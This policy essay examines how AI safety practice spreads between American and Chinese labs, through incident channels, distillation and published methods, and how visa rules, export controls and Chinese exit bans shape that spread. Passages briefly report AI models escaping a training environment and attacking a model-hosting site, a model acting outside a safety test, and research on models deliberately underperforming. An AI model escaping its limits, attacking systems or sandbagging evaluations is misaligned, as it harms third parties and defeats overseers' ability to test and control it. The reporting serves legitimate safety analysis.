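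The new dialogue began in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither leader agreed to slow anything down. None of these accounts describes officials comparing tests or working through an incident together.

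A channel for sharing incident reports could still carry some useful lessons. AI agents from both countries have escaped their intended limits. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the models that later acted outside the scope of a safety test. A page describing what went wrong and which alarm went off first might help another lab avoid the same problem.

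But a bare notice that something had happened would not convey safety practice. A notice that went no further than a ministry wouldn't reach the engineers, just as the warnings from Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Whether the new channel does better will depend on what the notices contain and who receives them.

Chinese companies have meanwhile turned down some official visitors. In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first trip of its kind in seven years. They met officials and think tank experts but could not get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman,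 called this "itself a data point".

It is a weak one for safety practice. The commission studies China's military, economic and technological progress for American lawmakers, so a company could have sound reasons to avoid it and still welcome a visiting tester. Z.ai worked openly on safety with Concordia AI in the same year. The refusals do show that companies, or officials above them, are choosing their foreign contacts with care. (American labs are choosy too. Anthropic and OpenAI only nearly agreed to test each other's public models in 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.)

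### Copying a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to be more likely to give those answers to the same questions.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers, including its refusals. If the training questions include requests for help with poisons and the teacher declined them, the student will tend to decline similar requests. A Chinese lab could thus pick up some of an American company's caution without running a test or hiring anyone.

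American officials and companies say that Chinese labs distill American models on a large scale. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China alleged that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. They cited federal investigations as finding that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information to detect such attempts, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). The committees favor tougher measures against Chinese AI, and their report has a classified annex that the public can't check. Their allegation also concerns what models can do, and a model that copies another's abilities doesn't necessarily copy its refusals.

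Few refusals will probably survive. A company that copies a model to improve its own coding has little use for refusals and may delete them. Tse and colleagues point out that even harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A student that learns only the teacher's coding could therefore end up less cautious than before.

The test results on Chinese models are hard to interpret. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests but never refused during long tasks that involved building attacks. That pattern could come from copying many short refusals from another model, or from training on short questions the company wrote itself. Moonshot is a slightly better case because the US government has accused it of improperly using Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, any caution Kimi K3 gained from those models did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

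A better test would be to train two copies of one model on a teacher model's answers, keeping the refusals for one copy and removing them for the other, and then compare how both respond to new harmful requests, including long tasks. If the first copy refused many more of them, distillation would be one way for this part of safety practice to reach other labs.

A student model that copied the refusals perfectly would still lack the reasoning behind them. Suppose that letting a harmful request through does 99 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. By the formula given earlier for misuse alarms, a company should block any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. If the next model is far more capable and a missed request does ten times as much harm, the threshold should fall to about 0.1 percent. The student has learned only the old threshold, and the refusals it copied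 don't contain the information needed to update it.

Distillation also can't copy some safeguards because they are separate from the model. For example, when Anthropic's classifiers block a request, an older model usually answers instead. A company that saved that answer would be copying the older model and would learn nothing about how the classifier works.

### Methods developed in China

Chinese researchers have also produced their own safety methods, some of which could help American labs. Liu and colleagues built a system in which one AI team attacks software while another repairs it, and found that this contest led to more successful repairs. They also trained models to resist manipulation by other models, which reduced shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62 percent. In another experiment, models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5 percent of their training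 data was flawed.

Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has developed its own frontier-risk tests. The paper describing them, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lists 21 authors, all with only Chinese affiliations. This shows that such work no longer depends on a foreign partner, though it doesn't show where the researchers studied. The work still builds on other research. Liu and colleagues, for example, took their hacking puzzles from an existing benchmark and cited METR's measurements of how quickly AI agents are improving.

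The open-weight framework may be the most useful export, because American companies that release weights also give up control of their models. Tse and colleagues had to ask which protections remain after that. They concluded that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable defenses, and that developers should set lower danger thresholds for models whose weights they plan to release.

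Adoption of this work abroad is harder to show. According to Zhou's publication list, international AI safety institutions have adopted the 2025 Shanghai report, credited there to Chen, Lu and colleagues, but the list doesn't name the institutions. Former US officials see another benefit for Washington, one closer to intelligence than to safety practice. They told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks could offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

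### Which safety activities these routes can supply

Refusal training is the easiest of the five activities to learn without anyone changing jobs, because the methods and many of the test questions are public. Distillation might also give a lab a starting point. A lab can copy the design of a misuse classifier too, but it can't copy a threshold that suits its own users and model.

Labs can repeat published experiments on models that recognize when they are being tested, and Shanghai AI Lab has already tested whether models deliberately underperform. Reading transcripts with enough suspicion still takes practice. Rules for halting a release also spread easily in writing. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and any company could copy that procedure from Tse and colleagues' description. None of these routes can give a safety team the authority to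 block a release.

Elicitation is the hardest kind of know-how to supply. Software, lists of techniques and sample tasks have all reached China, and a lab that uses them will find dangerous abilities it would otherwise have missed. But they don't teach researchers to recognize when a low score is wrong, and distillation can't teach that at all. A visiting tester could teach it by working on the same model as her hosts for a few weeks, but the reported visits and talks between Americans and Chinese have not included anything like that.

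## Visa rules, export controls and exit bans

Both governments have made it harder for testers to visit foreign labs or take jobs there. American rules affect whether a Chinese researcher can enter the country, what it costs a lab to hire her, and which tests she may run there. Chinese rules affect whether she can leave China again after returning home. Nobody has measured how these rules affect safety know-how, so conclusions about their effect are mainly inferred from how the rules work.

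### Entering the United States and staying

Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student and exchange visas. It covers people with past or present ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy", Beijing's effort to put civilian technology to military use. It exempts undergraduates and doesn't list the institutions. Joe Biden left it in place. Because the restriction depends on where people have studied or worked, it applies equally to students who want to make AI models safer and those who want to make them more capable.

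In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students were welcome. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) also describes social media checks and a proposed rule that would cap a student's stay at four years, less time than most doctorates take. In a survey of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay, 18 percent said they would "definitely" not have come under such a cap, and another 31 percent said "probably" not. The survey measured intentions, and early government figures for 2025 suggested that enrollment had fallen less than some observers expected.

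Many graduates then need an H-1B visa, which lets an employer hire a foreign professional for a few years. In September 2025 Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) applied it to people outside the United States. People already in the country on student visas were exempt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). OpenAI could therefore hire a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to hire a researcher in Beijing.

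A federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee on June 8, 2026. An appeals court let the government keep charging it until July 24, according to the University of Michigan's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). Trump extended his order for another year anyway. In late October, an injunction from Massachusetts still barred the government from collecting the fee, and three appeals were pending, according to Prokerala's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026).

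The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate fee that would apply to the Stanford student too. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit on H-1B visas, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Universities would not pay because they are exempt from the limit, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). The fee would therefore make hiring her cheaper for a university than for a company, and she is less likely to learn at a university how a frontier lab tests its models for dangerous abilities.

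No frontier lab would give up a researcher it badly wanted over the fee. Kraus notes that pay packages for the most sought-after people have reached nine figures. The fee is more likely to make a junior tester lose her job offer, or to deter a small testing company from hiring from abroad.

### What a lab may show its foreign staff

Export controls can limit what a researcher may see at work, even with a valid visa. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing a Chinese engineer a controlled design in San Francisco is legally much like mailing it to Beijing. Sharing controlled technology in conversation can also count as a release.

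Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons under these rules, so the rules mostly affect people on temporary visas. Limits on each country's share of green cards can make Chinese and Indian applicants wait years, so they stay under the rules longer than most of their colleagues.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, describes how employers should handle this. A lab that wanted to hire the imaginary engineer from Beijing would go through roughly these steps:

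1. The lab lists what her job would let her reach and checks it against the government's control lists. Unpublished source code and some details of how a model is trained may be on them.
2. It checks her citizenship, because the same code may need a license for one country and not for another.
3. It certifies in her H-1B petition either that she needs no license or that it will get one before she sees anything controlled.
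4. If she needs a license, the lab applies for her individually and sends her résumé, which officials assess for the risk that she would pass the technology on. It keeps her away from the controlled work until they answer.
5. It sets rules on which employees may reach which material and how, then trains its staff and checks that they comply.

A technology control plan contains those rules. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Defense contractors and chip companies have used such plans for decades. Upadhyay notes that a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison, which gives legal departments good reason to err toward restricting too much.

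AI labs have a problem that a chip factory doesn't. The factory's secrets are in files, which it can lock. A model produces new information on request, and nobody can classify an answer before reading it. Khawam and Schnabel, who wrote the Just Security article, therefore recommend that labs log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. (A log like that would also preserve a record of how a skilled tester works, so a lab that kept one would be writing down part of her know-how.)

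The rules are strictest for Chinese nationals. Existing exceptions let citizens of partner countries see certain controlled technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers China. Under the separate arms-export rules, the US government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A test of whether a model can help design a chemical weapon might produce information covered by either set of rules, and the lab can't always tell beforehand which. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to bar some employees from work meant to draw out weapons-related answers, including certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but not from using the models in general.

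This probably matters more for safety know-how than any visa rule. A lab may never have given a Chinese citizen without a green card access to its biological tests. Khawam and Schnabel described what the law could require, and no public source shows how many labs follow that reading. At labs that do, Chinese researchers on temporary visas are the least likely to have learned the part of safety testing that is hardest to learn from a document, and they also have the least to keep them in America.

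### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered people inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The department had seen reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

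Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched the two models off for everyone, and its own foreign employees also lost access. On June 26 the government allowed a limited group of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

For up to 18 days, a Canadian or Chinese safety researcher at Anthropic could not test the company's most capable released models. Public accounts don't cover how much safety work stopped. The government issued the order because of a reported weakness in the safeguards, and may have shut out some of the people best able to fix it.

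While the ban was in force, Anthropic also amended its privacy policy so that it could collect information about users' citizenship. If it can now tell foreigners from Americans, it could obey a similar future order by cutting off only the foreigners. That would disrupt its American customers much less, so they would have less reason to object.

Foreign staff at other labs also have reason to worry, because the government lifted the controls on those two models only and could impose the same requirement on the next one. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether. Companies objected, and the executive order on AI that Trump signed that month did not include the ban.

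### Leaving China

China's published rules are narrower than the practices that anonymous sources describe, so it helps to keep the two apart.

The published rules are exit and entry provisions that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2026. They took effect on September 15. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) describes the grounds on which the authorities may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave. One ground is illegal activity abroad that endangers national security or interests, for which a ban lasts from six months to three years after the person comes home. Another is breaking the rules on export controls or on technology imports and exports in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The provisions set no time limit for that kind of ban. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they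 may withhold notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

An engineer who only takes a job in California has not obviously broken these rules. But she may not know whether her employer's unpublished methods count as controlled technology, and the wording gives officials broad discretion. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only once there were cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

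The unpublished restrictions seem to have come earlier. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information and partly because the Americans might detain them. By May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any overseas trip if the state considered them strategically important. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) added that the restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives, but that outsiders did not know whether they depended on seniority or on role.

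Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, relays a September Bloomberg report that the approval requirement now covers the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chips, even for short trips. It isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to every restricted person's family. Bloomberg's sources expected officials to add more people over time.

These accounts are consistent, but the May and September reports are not independent, because Nusca and Newtalk both relied on Bloomberg, which used anonymous sources. Only one case has firmer evidence. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and stopped the company's co-founders from leaving the country. Newtalk found no evidence that this case directly led to the wider controls.

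### Leakage, vetting and lost talent

Some American officials and legislators see a researcher's move to China as a leak. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology presented a version of this view to Congress's advisory commission on China in April 2026. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists the recruitment of experts alongside chip smuggling and the copying of models, and includes tacit knowledge of how to train models among the things China may want. Lohn compared this knowledge with what engineers need to know to run the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stolen blueprints won't keep one running, because that takes decades of unwritten experience held by teams of engineers.

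People who take this view can argue that nobody can take knowledge back once a researcher has explained it to her new colleagues. They can also point out that the known recruits from US labs mostly build models. If a typical recruit brings a lot of knowledge about capabilities and hardly any about safety practice, stopping her could leave the world safer, even if a useful lesson is sometimes lost.

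Lohn expects people to matter less as carriers of know-how in future. Companies are reorganizing their work around AI agents, which means putting what experienced staff know into a form that computers can read. A thief could then copy a few files to get knowledge that used to require hiring an engineer. If Lohn is right, protecting that knowledge will depend less on visa rules and more on computer security.

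Khawam and Schnabel want labs to judge people individually, with stricter checks for those who could do more harm. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government watch lists. They would look more closely at the foreign contacts of those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations, and would most closely scrutinize the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. Khawam and Schnabel also want the government to help, partly because of a California law on background reports. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can keep companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to let the candidate see the report.

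Individual vetting would let many more Chinese researchers work on safety than a ban by nationality would. But under the arms-export rules that Khawam and Schnabel take as one model, screeners look for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. Almost anyone who grew up in Shanghai and still has parents there travels back and talks to Chinese nationals. Unless screeners discount family ties, individual vetting could come close to a ban by nationality. Meeting Chinese safety researchers at a workshop could also count against a tester, since it would show up as contact with Chinese nationals.

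Other critics think restrictions push talented people toward China. Kraus argues that able people will exist whatever the United States does, so its policies can only affect where they work. He thinks China is already close behind, which limits how much it could gain by copying, and that labs have other defenses against the few people who would steal. Lohn partly agrees, which sets him apart from the officials who mainly fear leaks. He told the commission that American policies that drove foreign researchers away had helped China recruit, and he urged Congress to attract and keep more of them.

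Kraus also cites an economics paper suggesting that tensions during Trump's first term deterred some Chinese researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang blame tighter visa rules for part of the shift toward working in China, but they did not separate the effect of visas from that of a booming job market. Ma has made the same argument to Beijing, telling the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks", according to Nusca.

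Failed prosecutions have probably done as much as visa rules to make Chinese researchers feel unwelcome. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also charged academics with hiding links to China. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, after a jury could not agree on a verdict. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent around the time the campaign ended. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.

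Those figures measure fear among academics, and most people who think about leaving stay. No comparable survey covers AI lab staff, who saw Linwei Ding convicted of a real theft. Fear can also affect researchers who never move. One who worries about how an email to Beijing will look may stop answering technical questions from there, including harmless ones about why a safety test gave an odd result.

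### Effects on what people learn and carry

American restrictions make Chinese researchers more likely to go home, but those who go may have learned less first. For safety know-how, the loss of learning could easily be the larger effect, so more departures need not bring more safety practice to China. To take invented numbers, suppose 30 researchers a year return from US labs and 5 percent of them, or 1.5 a year, have tested models for dangerous abilities. If harsher rules doubled returns to 60 but kept so many people off the tests that only 1 percent had any experience of them, the figure would drop to 0.6. Returns would have to rise fivefold, to 150 a year, just to make up for the lost experience.

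The effect of restricting access to dangerous-capability tests also depends on timing. New recruits who are kept away from the tests gain no testing skills to take home later. People who have run the tests for years already have those skills, and suddenly cutting them off gives them a reason to leave. The June order cut off experienced testers in this way, but it ended before many could have changed jobs over it. A permanent version could well lead more of them to move to Beijing than any recruiter has persuaded to go.

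China's exit controls apply to people leaving the country, so a Chinese tester in San Francisco can still go home. Once she is there, the controls can stop her from moving back to the US or making the short visits that might keep her skill current. She could still share what she knows within China, but it would gradually go out of date.

The controls may also discourage some people from returning. A researcher willing to spend three years in Beijing might refuse if she could not be sure of being allowed to leave, or if her husband would need permission to visit his sister in Canada. Bloomberg suggested that people at the start of their careers may similarly feel they must choose early between staying in China and leaving for good.

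These rules most obviously hinder visits from China to American labs. Today's counterpart of the Moscow physicist who helped Glasgow might be a DeepSeek engineer who had found a weakness in a common safety test and wanted to show Anthropic. She might need Beijing's approval to travel and a US visa, and Anthropic's lawyers would have to decide what she could see. Some people still travel. Concordia AI's staff visited San Francisco in October 2026, but Concordia doesn't build frontier models, and its staff may not be on any list of people whose travel is restricted.

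Very little of this has been measured:

| Restriction | Likely effect on safety know-how reaching Chinese labs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 and limits on student visas | Less, because fewer people learn it in America | Surveys measure students' intentions; the effect on know-how is inferred |
| H-1B fees | Unclear, since more graduates may go home but fewer will have worked at a lab | Inferred; courts have blocked one fee, and the other was only a proposal in August |
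| Keeping Chinese nationals off weapons-related tests | Less, especially of elicitation | Inferred from the law; nobody has counted the labs that do it |
| Sudden loss of access for current staff | More at first, if experienced testers leave | The loss of access in June is documented; the effect on departures is inferred |
| Fear of prosecution | More returns, but fewer conversations across the border | A survey measures fear among academics; the rest is inferred |
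| Chinese travel approvals and exit bans | Fewer visits and fewer moves back to America | Inferred, partly from anonymous reports |

All of these rules also miss some people who could carry safety know-how. An American citizen who has tested models at OpenAI needs no visa to join ByteDance's new safety team in San Jose, and a Chinese exit ban cannot stop her from leaving work there. She would still be exporting controlled technology if she explained it to colleagues in Beijing on a video call, but rules based on nationality would not have kept her from learning how to test models.

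### Telling a safety lesson from a leak

A rule that allowed safety practice to spread but blocked capabilities would have to be based on what a person would pass on. Visa rules are mostly based on nationality, past institutions and type of employer. China's travel approvals reportedly depend on how important a person is to the state, and its published exit bans depend on whether someone has broken the law. None of these would treat a safety tester differently from a colleague who makes models more capable.

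Export controls apply to the information itself and classify it by its possible uses, not by the purpose of the person who has it. Elicitation methods can also help someone build a weapon, so the controls are likely to cover that part of a tester's know-how first. They are less likely to cover her experience of training models to refuse requests or setting thresholds for misuse alarms.

The export rules generally don't restrict published information. If a lab posts a warning that a common test gives misleadingly low scores unless the model gets 200 attempts and a working set of tools, a Chinese engineer can read it immediately, and no one needs a license. Labs can therefore often share safety lessons across the border by publishing them. But people still have to pass on tacit judgment through visits and job changes, which both governments are restricting.

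Officials could still make exceptions. American licenses can come with conditions, and Chinese officials can approve travel. The two governments could each let a few testers meet for two weeks to work on an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and limit their discussion to an agreed list of methods. The testers might still learn from one another how to get more out of any model, but the risk would be smaller than with a permanent job change because each tester would go home afterward and neither lab would have to reveal its own weights or code. Neither government is publicly known to have used its discretion this way.
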